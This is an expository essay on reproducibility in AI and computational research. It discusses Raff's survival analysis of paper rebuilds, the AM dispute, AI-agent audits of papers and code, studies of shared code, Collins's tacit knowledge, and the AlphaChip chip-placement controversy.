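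### Counting time instead of failures

In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2021) treats a failed attempt as a paper he had not rebuilt yet, because one of his successes took four and a half years, with breaks, and would have counted as a failure if he had stopped after four.

Survival analysis comes from medicine, where researchers use it to study how long patients live, including patients who are still alive when the study ends. Here the event is a successful rebuild. The basic model is

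λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(β · x)

λ is the rate of success at time t among papers that he has not yet rebuilt, λ₀ is a base rate that may change over time, x is the list of a paper's features, and β contains the weight of each feature.

Raff took the start dates from his reference manager and the end dates from the public history of his code. This gave him times for 90 of the 162 successes, with a median of 53.5 days and a mean of 218.8. He had no times for the failures, so he assumed 218.8 days for each, and found similar patterns when he assumed 53.5. He left out the other 72 successes, so failures make up 51% of the papers he analysed in 2021, compared with 36% of the original set.

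Ease of reading again had the clearest effect. Papers that needed only one reading had 4.46 times the base rate of success, while those that needed six or more had 0.27 times the base rate, a difference of about 17 times. Raff describes these figures as changes in the time needed, which would be exact only if the base rate were constant over time.

The new analysis also qualified some earlier findings. In a more flexible model, the time needed rose for papers published since 2005, though the simpler model above showed no effect of year. Papers with many graphs took longer to rebuild but were no less likely to work. Papers with released code took less time, even though Raff had not used the code. He suspects he tried harder when he believed the result was real.

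If Raff is right, persistence affects the outcome, and anyone who claims that "a competent reader can rebuild it" should also state how long the reader should try. A team that gives up after three weeks has stopped well before half of Raff's timed successes were finished. But his figures count calendar days, including days when he was working on something else, so a team cannot use them to estimate how much work to budget for.

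### How far one person's attempts can go

Raff made all the attempts in both studies, so we can't tell whether a paper he failed to rebuild was badly written or just did not suit him. He chose papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was writing. Some described well-known algorithms that other people had already rebuilt many times, and he could use lecture notes to understand them. His success with those papers is weak evidence that the paper alone was enough.

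His measure of readability is partly circular. He counted how many times he had to read a paper before he felt he had implemented the whole method. Someone who is failing to rebuild a system will go back to the paper, so extra readings may reflect that difficulty as well as bad writing. This probably exaggerates the strongest relationship in the study.

The sample also ends in 2017, and he never succeeded with a paper that needed a cluster, so the 63.5% is a poor guide to rebuilding a large language model. But it is good evidence that one persistent programmer could rebuild most of the methods he chose without the authors' code, and that he often failed when he needed an answer from the authors and did not get one.

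### The dispute over AM

Researchers were arguing about incomplete descriptions long before Raff. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that started with elementary ideas about sets and used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for interesting new concepts. Lenat (1977) reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts within an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

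Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that much AI research rested on impressive programs whose theoretical content was unclear, and used Lenat's program AM as their example. They examined his written accounts to see whether a reader could tell how AM produced its reported results. They did not try to rebuild the program, so their criticism leaves open whether it did what Lenat reported.

Lenat admitted that his description was sloppy in places, but argued that it could not have been too bad, because Ritchie and Hanna had correctly guessed what he meant in a whole series of cases. He said they had misunderstood him on another point. His thesis listed more than 240 separate rules, but he had often programmed several of them as one block of code, and AM had about 150 rules if each block counted as one. A reader can guess correctly many times and still build a different program, and she won't know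 which guesses were right until the author tells her.

*Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), the published reply by Lenat and John Seely Brown, also offered a new explanation of AM's success. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, traces how the explanations changed. Lenat had credited the heuristics in his thesis, but he and Brown now credited the way AM stored concepts, as short programs in the language Lisp. Mathematical ideas are so compact in Lisp that a small change to one often produces another meaningful idea. In 1987 Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum blamed the program's eventual limits on its lack of general knowledge about the world.

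Dietterich complained that nobody had tested any of these explanations. He proposed another, that AM's basic operations for creating concepts would lead to interesting mathematics even without clever guidance. As evidence, he cited Weimin Shen, a student who had rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and much else by applying a set of operations by brute force.

AM is a harder case for this view than a paper that omits a threshold. If a paper should tell readers what makes the result happen, the accounts of AM failed, because Lenat himself changed his mind about why AM worked. Solving this would have taken ablations rather than more detail, for example running AM without its heuristics to see what it still found.

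In November 2023, after Lenat's death, enthusiasts found the source files of AM and its successor EURISKO in an archive of Stanford computer files. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* that one of the enthusiasts has since run EURISKO almost unchanged. The files can show how Lenat organised the rules, but someone still has to experiment with them to find out which parts mattered.

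The incomplete descriptions were still useful. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes a partial rebuild of AM and EURISKO. Haase programmed the first version almost directly from Lenat's accounts, and the work helped him identify one reason AM stopped making progress. The rule that had taken AM from lists to numbers produced a kind of concept that the same rule could not process, so the rule worked only once.

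### Thirteen astronomy papers

A recent audit outside AI research shows how common gaps are even in a leading journal. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to retrace the analyses in thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature*. The agents went through each paper twice, using different language models, and a human specialist reviewed every problem on the final list. Eleven of the thirteen papers did not specify a single way to get from the public data to the published number.

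Under Wang and colleagues' strict test, a paper fails if an independent agent has to make any choice that the paper does not settle, whether or not the choice affects the conclusion. The Titans and LLaMA papers would fail too. In one of the eleven papers, the agents found three different figures, 330, 1,000 and 200, for the number of simulations in what seemed to be the same test. In another, they could not find the range or step size for a search over possible values. Like Ritchie and Hanna, Wang and colleagues were mainly checking descriptions. They warn that some of the problems may come from errors in extracting the text, and that none should count as proof of a mistake in the original work.

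Wang and colleagues measured how much such gaps could change the result of another paper, a 2022 study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The original authors reported that the stars spread over about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or nearly 9,000 light-years. Wang and colleagues identified three choices the paper left open: which stars to include (three options), whether to leave out part of the sky (two), and whether to correct a known bias in the distance measurements (two). They ran all 12 combinations. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (20% below to 31% above the published figure), and only one came close to 2.7.

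That combination included the correction for bias. The paper gave the size of the correction, with a reference, but the agents had not realised that they should apply it in this calculation. An experienced astronomer might have done so automatically. The apparent gap in the description was therefore partly a failure of the reader, and the audit's eleven out of thirteen could be lower if human specialists did the work. The matching number also does not prove that the agents found the original method. When they followed the stated rules for selecting stars, they got nearly 30,000, while the original authors had used about 18,000 to 20,000.

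Wang and colleagues' description of their audit is also incomplete. They left the names of the language models and the number of runs to be filled in later, so a reader could not repeat the audit from the paper.

### Incomplete papers with true results

The main objection is that a paper can be incomplete and its result still true. Raff's correspondence probably contains examples. If the authors' replies supplied missing details in even some of the 22 cases, those papers were not enough to rebuild from, yet their claims held up once he had the details. A failed rebuild before the reply would have been evidence of a gap in the paper, but little evidence against the method.

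People who hold this view can accept that a result may be true even if a rebuild fails. They can reply that authors still have to support their claims, and that readers do not have to assume an unexplained result is right. If the description fits many systems and only some of them reach the published score, the paper has not shown that the described method reaches it. Anything else the authors may know is not evidence that a reader can check.

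The reply is right about claims that depend on the missing detail. It goes too far if it treats every gap as fatal, because a gap can undermine one claim in a paper without affecting another. In the study of old stars, every attempt by the agents found that stars poor in heavy elements cluster towards the centre of the galaxy. The description was good enough to support that finding, but not to determine the figure of 2.7 kiloparsecs.

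The same distinction applies to the chemical-name finder. If the team tries both the average and the product with a range of sensible thresholds, and every version beats the dictionary program, the missing details cast doubt on the claim of 84% recall but not on the claim that the two scores help. Until the original authors say which formula and threshold they used, a reader cannot tell which system the 420 names are evidence for.

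## The view that code and data are the real description

Releasing the chemical-name finder's program would settle both open questions, because the code would show whether it averages or multiplies the two scores and what threshold it uses. Some researchers conclude that a system's program and data are its real description, and that the paper only summarises them. On this view, a failed rebuild is unsurprising and shows little, because the rebuilder worked from the summary.

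Jon Claerbout, a geophysicist at Stanford, came to this view through his work on underground imaging. Buckheit and Donoho (1995) summarized it in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, writing that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the complete set of programs and instructions that produced the figures. They compared publishing results without the software to announcing a theorem without its proof.

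Their own software package, WaveLab, produces the figures in their group's articles on wavelets, a mathematical tool for analysing signals and images. It had more than 700 files when they wrote about it, and no article could explain every choice in them. With the files, another researcher could redo a figure in less than an hour instead of spending several weeks programming it from scratch.

Authors also forget what they did. In a story that combines two real incidents, Buckheit and Donoho describe a researcher who asked a colleague for the settings behind a published figure. The colleague had kept the paper vague because he no longer knew the settings, and when he tried to recreate the figure he got only ugly results. A saved program can preserve settings that its authors have forgotten and so could not include in a paper. It also keeps many of the tacit details.

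In another of their stories, a graduate student keeps telling a professor that the professor's idea doesn't work. The idea, the student's program, or the settings may be wrong, or the student may be looking at the wrong aspect of the results. They cannot find out which by talking, so the professor has to work with the student's own programs and data. Someone who rebuilds a system and gets a low score has to distinguish the same four possibilities.

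Pedersen (2008), in *Empiricism Is Not a Matter of Faith*, made the case for this view in NLP with an invented story about the "Zigglebottom Tagger", a program that labels words. A reader can't get the code, so she spends three months on and off rebuilding the tagger from a journal article, and her version does no better than the tagger she already had. More than a year later, the tagger's creator, Zigglebottom, sends her the code he has. It is incomplete and undocumented, and the student who wrote it doesn't answer email, so the reader gives up.

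Pedersen thinks publications have too little room to describe modern methods in full, so he doesn't blame the article. He criticizes researchers for judging methods by small differences in score and then taking the scores on trust. He argues that they should either care less about small differences and more about ideas, or treat the software as a necessary part of the evidence. The argument is strongest for claims about exact scores, because a tiny undocumented step can put one system ahead of another.

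### Thirty highly cited studies

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tested how much shared code helps. They took the ten most cited empirical AI articles from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, then dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get. Of the remaining 22, seven came with code and data and 15 with data only. The team used the original code where it existed and wrote any missing parts, but had to rebuild the method for the 15 papers without code. They spent at most 40 working hours on each paper and did not contact the authors.

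The team counted one method on one dataset as one experiment. An experiment agreed with the original if it gave an identical result or led to the same conclusion.

| Material available | All completed experiments agreed | Some agreed | None agreed | No experiment completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If partial agreement counts as success, the team reproduced six of the seven papers with code (86%) and five of the 15 without (33%). If code made no difference, papers with code would get six or more of the 11 successes only about 3% of the time. Researchers who share code may also do more careful work, which could explain some of the gap. But Raff never looked at released code in his rebuilds, and papers that had it did only slightly better, so much of the benefit probably comes from using the code. With only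 22 papers, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. *RECLAIM* (2026) makes a similar comparison using AI agents and much newer papers.

The successes were also often partial, because the team ignored experiments it had not finished when it judged whether a paper was reproduced. It completed 19 of the 55 experiments in the five papers in the top left cell, including only one of the ten in one paper. It could not finish four of the seven papers with shared code because some of the code was missing. The 86% therefore means only that the team could usually reproduce some part of a paper with code.

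Gundersen and colleagues recorded 20 types of problem, 69 times in all. These are some of them:

| Problem | Papers affected | Of these, not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous description of the implementation | 12 | 7 |
| Settings not given | 6 | 2 |
| Dataset found online differs from the one described | 5 | 5 |
| Split into training and test data not described | 4 | 4 |
| Code for the method but not for the experiments | 5 | 1 |
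| Random seeds not given | 4 | 0 |
| Unclear which version of the code produced the results | 3 | 0 |
| Poorly documented code | 1 | 0 |

They conclude that the quality of the data documentation matters, while the quality of the code documentation does not, as long as the authors share the code.

The conclusion about data is plausible, since a rebuilder with the wrong data can't expect to get the right number, however good her program is. But the failure of all five papers with a mismatched dataset is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Only one paper with code failed, so at least four of those five had no code, and two thirds of the papers without code failed overall.

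The conclusion about code is much weaker. Only a paper that shares code can have badly documented code, and six of the seven papers that shared code succeeded, so almost any problem with the code would look harmless. The team recorded poor documentation just once. It also fitted a statistical model to predict from the problem types which papers would fail. The model was right for 91% of the papers, but these were the same 22 papers it was fitted to.

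*ReproBridge* (2026) adds newer evidence that the state of the code matters. AI agents tried to reproduce published results from either the released code or a refined version, and every model succeeded more often with the refined version. The tests also showed why a matching number needs checking. In one case, a pass through the data took 32.5 seconds, but the reports gave 206 seconds, which was a projection to the full dataset.

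### Code that does not run

Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics: Is Source Code Enough?*, had far less success with shared code. They picked eight papers at random from the 723 at EMNLP 2021, a leading NLP conference, that linked to code. They got results from two. The other six failed for ordinary reasons:

- Two papers came without instructions, and the team could not work out which code produced which result.
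- One needed a file of pre-trained word representations that was no longer online.
- One trained successfully, but the team could not install the package that computed the score.
- Two stopped with errors. The original authors of one supplied a fix, too late for the team to test it.

Arvan and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if it produced any results. In one of the two successes, they had the resources for only one pass through the training data instead of 200. Their accuracy of 87.7% was close to the published 90.5%, but the change in training made it a different experiment.

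The other success was a rerun of ReasonBERT, a language model that its developers had trained to reason. On a question-answering test, one version had a published F1 of 33.2 out of 100, against 9.9 for the older model BERT. In the rerun they scored 5.81 and 5.78, so almost all of the advantage disappeared. A second version of ReasonBERT still did well, with 34.8 against a published 41.3. Arvan and colleagues point out that the models had only 16 training examples, so the random seed could change the scores a lot. Under the definitions used here, the first version's rerun is a negative result, even though the code ran without problems.

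*Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics: Are We Willing to Share?* (Wieling, Rawee and van Noord, 2018) followed up Pedersen's complaint ten years later. According to Arvan and colleagues, Wieling's team tried to reproduce the results of ten papers using the code and data provided, and got close for six.

These rates measure different things. Gundersen and colleagues chose famous papers and were willing to write missing code, while Arvan and colleagues chose papers at random and ruled out rebuilding them. Arvan and colleagues also admit that their lack of expertise may have contributed to the failures. The contrast suggests that shared code is most useful to people with the time and skill to repair it.

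Arvan and colleagues want conferences to require a self-contained package that includes the code, all the software it needs, a script for each published result and a small experiment that runs quickly. Such a package would have prevented most of the six failures, because it would not depend on a web page or outside software that might disappear.

### What the released code leaves out

Even code that runs may cover only part of a paper. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their system, AuditOwl, uses a language model to compare a paper's claims with its code. They applied it to 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from the conference and could retrieve code for 87. AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in those 87, a median of seven per paper, and classed 388 of them as high or medium severity.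 Most were missing code or mismatches between what the paper describes and what the code does. It found the code that produced every traced result in only 8% of the papers.

Each finding cites specific places in the paper and the code, so a person can check it quickly. About half the findings also have a small program that tests them. Before counting a finding, the system tried to refute it in a separate pass. Eleven machine-learning researchers then judged 120 findings from 30 papers. They considered two findings (1.7%) incorrect and 12 (10%) either incorrect or trivial.

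This is good evidence that AuditOwl has high precision, but it doesn't show what share of the real discrepancies AuditOwl finds, which may be low. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a set of lecture slides, cites a separate test with 92 real discrepancies between papers and code, in which the best recall was 46.7%. If AuditOwl misses a similar share, the 87 papers have far more than 609 discrepancies. The 8% could be wrong in the other direction, because AuditOwl may have overlooked existing code. But the reviewers seldom found such mistakes, so the true figure is probably still low.

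If the code is the real description, about nine in ten of these papers are incomplete, though their results may still be correct. Some releases are incomplete by design. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe papers that come with a trained model and the code to run it, but not the training code. Readers can use such a model but can hardly tell how the authors trained it or on what data.

Conferences could find some of these omissions before publication. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a process in which authors list every figure and table in the main text and how to produce each one. An AI agent examines the code, runs it where possible and compares the output with the paper. Authors have to respond only to problems the organisers approve. Such a list would have helped with the two EMNLP papers that came without instructions.

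### When the code and the paper disagree

Even complete, working code would leave a harder problem, because it can reproduce a result and still contain a bug. Suppose the original chemical-name team releases its program with a threshold of 0.6, and another group reruns it on the same patents and finds exactly 420 names. The program multiplies the two scores, as in the equation, but a bug makes the context score always 1. The product is therefore just the spelling score, and the surrounding words have no effect.

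A phrase might have a spelling score of 0.9 and a true context score of 0.5. The original program computes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and keeps the phrase. A rebuild that follows the paper computes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and discards it. A working context score can only lower the product, which is why the rebuild returns fewer phrases and found only 260 names.

The rerun finds the same 420 names, but the paper's explanation is still false, because the program would find them with the context score removed. One ablation would reveal this error, which reruns can't detect. Anyone who treats the code as the real description would call the rebuild wrong, even though only the rebuild does what the paper describes. The bug doesn't refute the idea of using a context score. A working one might help if the threshold were lower, or if the scores were averaged instead of multiplied.

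The source a rebuilder should follow therefore depends on what she wants to know. The code is usually better evidence of what produced the number, while the paper describes the idea that the number is supposed to support. To explain the 420, she should copy the program, including its bug, but to find out whether context helps, she should build what the paper describes. Either way, she should record the disagreement in her assumption log as a contradiction.

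The released code may also differ from the code that produced the published score. Hicsonmez and colleagues write that some authors improve a benchmark score with extra processing that they barely mention in the paper and leave out of the public code. For example, they may combine the outputs of several trained models or run one model on several altered copies of each input. Rerunning the public code then gives a lower score than the published one, and readers can't tell why from the paper or the code.

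Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that the paper conveys the idea and the code supports it, so the code has to match the paper. They have little sympathy for companies that keep their code secret. If the paper is detailed enough for a rebuild, they say, secrecy delays competitors only a little, and if it isn't, the paper has little scientific value.

Others doubt that sharing code is enough. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the reproducibility programme at NeurIPS 2019, encourages authors to share code but warns that the code may be wrong, and says there is significant value in rebuilding a method from its description. Raff and Farris (2022) go further in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, arguing that conferences ask reviewers whether a paper has code without having studied whether this makes research more reproducible, and that the focus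 on code can do harm.

Since many authors will not or cannot release everything, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose two smaller checks. Authors would submit their experiment logs, which reviewers would compare with the paper. They would also submit the system's outputs and the code that scores them, so reviewers could recompute the published number. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, the second check took about five minutes with a short script and 45 minutes to an hour with a longer one.

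The checks take little effort and would catch errors in copying and scoring. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could still forge the output files, and that logs do not fully rule out training on test data. Neither check would catch the broken context score, because the logs and the recomputed score would both match the published 420.

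## The view that a failed rebuild may be the rebuilder's fault

The researchers who built the chemical-name finder could respond to the rebuild's 260 names by saying that the team had rebuilt the program badly. Patents often split a long chemical name across two lines, for example, and people who work with patents know to join the halves before searching. If the team didn't know this, its program would miss names that the original found, even with the right formula and threshold.

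Researchers who hold this view see building an AI system as skilled work that depends on unwritten details, including some the original team never noticed. Experienced builders can tell from a graph of the training error that the learning rate is too high, or that a run has gone wrong and needs a restart. Released code preserves only some of this skill. A failed rebuild may therefore show only that the rebuilder lacked something the original team had.

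### Lasers and gravitational waves

The best-known evidence for this view comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had kept secret until 1970. In *Changing Order* (1985), he reports that no laboratory built a working one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had one, and advice from someone who had never built one was not enough. Some laboratories failed even with expert help.

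One tacit detail was that certain wires had to be short, since a circuit diagram shows only which parts a wire joins. A builder who happened to keep these wires short could succeed without knowing why, and then leave the detail out when explaining the laser to someone else.

These builders could tell whether they had succeeded, because a working laser burns things. Success was harder to judge in Collins's study of gravitational-wave detection. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected the waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. A good detector would find the waves if they were there, but physicists disagreed about whether they were. Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress. Researchers judge an experiment competent if it gives the right result, but they need a competent experiment to learn what the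 right result is.

The chemical-name team faces the same circular reasoning if the original authors accept only a score near 420 as proof of competence, because any failed rebuild would then count as incompetent.

To get out of the circle, both sides need a test of competence, such as a positive control, that does not depend on the disputed result. The physicists tried this by feeding artificial pulses into the bars to compare their sensitivity, but Weber objected that real waves might look different. Collins concluded that such tests cannot settle a dispute alone, because people can always question how closely a test resembles the real thing.

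Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that the critics had better reasons than Collins allowed. They had found clear mistakes in Weber's work, including a report of simultaneous signals from two detectors whose recordings were about four hours apart. One can see that this analysis is flawed without knowing whether gravitational waves exist.

### Google's method for laying out chips

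The longest dispute of this kind in AI is about chip design. In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system could lay out part of a chip in under six hours, with results at least as good as those of human experts in power use, performance and area. The system, now called AlphaChip, places macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. The rest of the chip is mostly standard cells, the many thousands of small logic gates that go between the macros.

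AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward and changes itself to earn more. It puts the macros on a grid one at a time. A simpler program then spreads groups of standard cells around them, and the system computes

proxy cost = wirelength + γ × density + λ × congestion

Density measures how tightly the components are packed, congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, and γ and λ set the weight of each. A lower cost gives a higher reward. The proxy cost is a quick substitute for the final measurements, which need much slower commercial software.

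Google published no code with the paper. In January 2022 it released Circuit Training, a program that it said reproduced the published method. Outsiders could read the training code, but Google supplied the functions that spread the standard cells and compute the proxy cost only in compiled form. It provided a public test design, the open-source processor Ariane, but kept the blocks of its own TPU AI chips secret.

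In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested the method at the University of California, San Diego. Their project was part rerun and part rebuild. They trained the system with Google's code, but wrote open versions of the two compiled functions and of simulated annealing, one of the baselines in *Nature*. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a change for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck.

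Cheng and colleagues complained in conference slides that Google had released too little code to reproduce the *Nature* results. What it had released also differed from the paper:

- The code needs a starting position for every component, which it uses to group the standard cells. The *Nature* paper does not mention this. In TILOS's *Our Progress*, a dated log of the project, the team calls the discovery, in June 2022, "very unexpected".
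- The *Nature* paper gives 0.01 for both γ and λ. The code has 1.0 and 0.5, and Google engineers recommended 0.5 for both. Cheng and colleagues followed the engineers.
- In the paper, how strongly two components count as connected depends on the number of registers (small storage elements) between them. The code counts only direct connections.
- In the paper, groups of standard cells sit at the centres of grid squares. In the code they can sit elsewhere.

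The TILOS team filled gaps as a careful rebuilder should. For the grouping step, it compared the main text of the *Nature* paper with the methods section and Google's answers to frequently asked questions. Google engineers also answered the team's questions from April 2022 on. The engineers trained the system themselves on one of the team's designs, and their training curve resembled the team's.

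Cheng and colleagues then tested three processor designs, each in two manufacturing technologies. Google's method did well on the smallest design, Ariane, where its layout in the older technology had better timing and slightly lower power use than a human expert's. The human experts did better on the larger designs. For BlackParrot, a processor with 220 macros, Google's method needed 36.8 metres of wire, while the expert needed 25.9. Simulated annealing reached a lower proxy cost than Google's method in four of the six cases and used less wire in five, but Google's method had better timing in four.

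### The charges and the answers

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego team had not run the published method. They added that even this weakened version beat RePlAce, the best public program when the *Nature* paper came out. That version had a lower proxy cost in all four cases that RePlAce could finish, but RePlAce used less wire in three of them.

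Cheng and colleagues answered with new experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Cheng and Kahng, for example, helped create RePlAce.

The most serious charge was that the team had skipped pre-training and trained the system from scratch on each design. Goldie and colleagues compare this to testing a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. For the *Nature* paper, the Google researchers had first trained the system for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks so that it could learn from experience. They reported that on Ariane, a system without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained system produced in six.

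Cheng and colleagues say they skipped pre-training because Google had provided no scripts for it. Goldie and colleagues reply that pre-training only means running the program on several chips, which the code had always allowed. Goldie and colleagues are right that the 2023 study left out an important part of the method. Pre-training was hardly a tacit detail, since the word "pre-train" appears 37 times in the *Nature* paper. Cheng and colleagues lacked the TPU blocks and, like other outsiders, could pre-train only on other chips.

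In August 2024 Google released a model that it had already trained on 20 TPU blocks. Cheng and colleagues trained this model further on each of their designs and compared it with training from scratch and with an improved version of simulated annealing. Some of the resulting proxy costs, where lower is better, were:

| Design | Macros | From scratch | Google's pre-trained model | Simulated annealing |
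|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Ariane, 7 nm | 133 | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.750 |
| Same, doubled | 266 | 0.876 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| Same, quadrupled | 532 | failed | 0.707 | 0.693 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 220 | 1.044 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 133 | 0.704 | 0.695 | 0.692 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 220 | 0.940 | 0.825 | 0.683 |
| MemPool, 12 nm | 324 | 1.107 | 0.943 | 0.956 |

(The nanometre figures are names for generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller ones are newer.)

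Pre-training helped in every row, and on the largest design training failed without it. Some of the improvement may have another cause, such as longer training. On the doubled Ariane, the pre-trained model trained for 86 hours and the other for 39. Even so, the results support Goldie and colleagues' complaint that the 2023 study had underestimated their method.

They do not restore the method's lead, since simulated annealing still had the lower cost in six of the seven rows. Its advantage on the Ariane designs is too small to mean much, because nine runs from scratch on another version of Ariane had a standard deviation of 0.010. Its advantage on BlackParrot is far too large for such variation between runs to explain. Annealing also needed much less computing. On the quadrupled Ariane it took 10 hours on 80 processor threads, while Google's model took 189 hours on 576 threads and eight graphics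 processors (GPUs).

Pre-training on other chips was a poor substitute for using Google's model. When Cheng and colleagues pre-trained a model on smaller versions of Ariane, its cost on the quadrupled design was 0.772, higher than the 0.707 for Google's. Their pre-training on altered copies of MemPool worked with three or four copies but failed with five or seven.

In 2023 the team used 26 processes to try out layouts, compared with Google's 512, and eight GPUs, compared with Google's 16. For the new study it raised the number of processes to 256 and found that adding more brought little extra speed. It kept the eight GPUs, citing a 2022 paper in which Google researchers had recommended that setup. Goldie and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that more GPUs give better layouts, but the experiment in that paper used at most eight. Google's original setup still had twice as many processes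 and GPUs, so the new study addresses most of the criticism about computing power, but not all of it.

A rebuild may fail because training stopped too early. The team had published full training curves for four of its six designs. Goldie and colleagues point out that two of these runs had broken down partway and the other two were still improving when training stopped. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained for twice as long and ran the program several times before concluding that it had failed on a design.

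They also found that the same program, with the same seed on the same machine, could succeed on one run and fail on the next. An outsider who tried it only once might get a bad run and blame the method. People who stress tacit details have in mind skills like knowing when to start again, but Google's users would need that skill too.

Google develops chips at 7 nm and below, while the 2023 tests used 45 nm and 12 nm designs. Wiring congestion differs in newer technologies, so Goldie and colleagues argue that the 2023 team should have adjusted γ and λ. The team had tried three settings on two academic test designs, and annealing did better each time.

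For the update, the team converted Google's own 7 nm version of Ariane into standard file formats, which gave it a positive control. Google's published figures for this design work out at a cost of 0.787, and the team reached 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained model. These scores are strong evidence that the team could run Google's program competently, whether or not the method beats its rivals. But Ariane is an easy design, as the team had shown in 2023, when shuffling its macros at random lengthened the wires by 16%, compared with 34% for BlackParrot. Someone could therefore run the program well on Ariane and still handle a TPU block badly.

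Goldie and colleagues warned that the rebuilding team might have introduced errors by rewriting Google's compiled functions. The team had already used Google's function to compute the proxy costs it reported in 2023, and it used its own versions mainly for the annealing baseline.

Their complaint about data was fairer. They say they asked more than ten times for the circuit files behind the 45 nm results and never got them, so they could not check the study either. Cheng and colleagues have since published all the code, scripts and data for the new study, but they cannot regenerate the grouped circuits they used in 2023, because the grouping program gives different groups each time it runs.

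The critics' finding about starting positions did not hold up. In 2023 they found that the final wires were 7% to 10% shorter with real starting positions than when every component started at a single point. They took this as evidence that Google's method depended on help the *Nature* paper didn't mention. Goldie and colleagues objected that starting everything in one corner produces useless groups of cells. When they removed the starting positions properly on a TPU block, the wirelength hardly changed.

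Cheng and colleagues repeated their test with newer code, longer training and a 7 nm design, and the advantage from starting positions disappeared. The wires were about 5% shorter without them. Cheng and colleagues report the change openly. Their new result shows that an outsider's surprising result can come from the outsider's own setup, as people who blame the rebuilder would expect.

### Evidence that stayed inside Google

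The remaining arguments depend on material that outsiders cannot examine. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind comparison from May 2020, in which engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. Google's method beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied. The procedure sounds careful, but the layouts are secret and the software licences forbid a public comparison.

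Google has also used the method in real chips, including for 25 layouts in the TPU generation called Trillium. This is good evidence that its engineers trust the layouts, but it does not show whether simulated annealing would have done as well on the same blocks. A separate team at Google reproduced the *Nature* results, first with the original code and then with its own. This makes a simple mistake less likely, but the second team worked at the same company as the inventors, and the laboratories in Collins's study also did best when they could talk to someone who had a working laser.

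Another group at Google reported the opposite in a manuscript called "Stronger Baselines", in which a better version of simulated annealing beat the method. Goldie and colleagues say an internal committee found that the manuscript's experiments did not support its claims. They also say they gave the committee one-line scripts that produced much better results for their method, enough to beat the stronger annealing. A public version of that demonstration would be their best defence, but they do not explain what the scripts changed.

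Satrajit Chatterjee, one of the manuscript's authors, sued Google, claiming it had fired him for challenging the *Nature* paper. The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer's whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023) reports a tentative ruling that let the case continue. The ruling concerned his dismissal, so it is not evidence about the layouts.

*Nature* investigated the criticisms and in September 2024 published an addendum that, according to Goldie and colleagues, upheld the work. Cheng and colleagues write that as of November 2025 no outside group had published a successful reproduction, but several outsiders had confirmed their annealing results. Researchers still build on AlphaChip's approach. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip with first treating macro placement as a reinforcement-learning problem, but criticises it for needing too many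 attempts to learn.

### Finding tacit details in related code

The pre-trained model shows that authors can hand over much of their experience as a file. When they don't, rebuilders can look for it elsewhere. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built PaperRepro, a system of AI agents that tries to recover tacit details automatically. They borrow three categories from Collins:

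- Relational knowledge is what authors leave out because they assume that readers know the related work.
- Somatic knowledge is, for Collins, bodily skill, like riding a bicycle. Li and colleagues use the term for what a programmer learns only by running the program.
- Collective knowledge consists of a research community's shared habits, such as its usual way of preparing data.

PaperRepro starts with the papers that the target paper cites and that have public code. Five language-model reviewers rank them by how useful their code looks, and the system keeps the best. For each part of the target system, it then decides whether it can copy code from a related program, must adapt that code, or must write new code. In one example, two older recommendation systems built a graph of similar items in different ways. PaperRepro chose the method it could copy without changes, which is also the method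 the target paper's official code uses.

Next the system runs the program, reads the errors and results, and repairs the code. Finally it consults a collection of habits it learned by rebuilding other papers. The collection includes only habits that recur in about half of a group of similar papers and also improve rebuilds of papers outside the training set.

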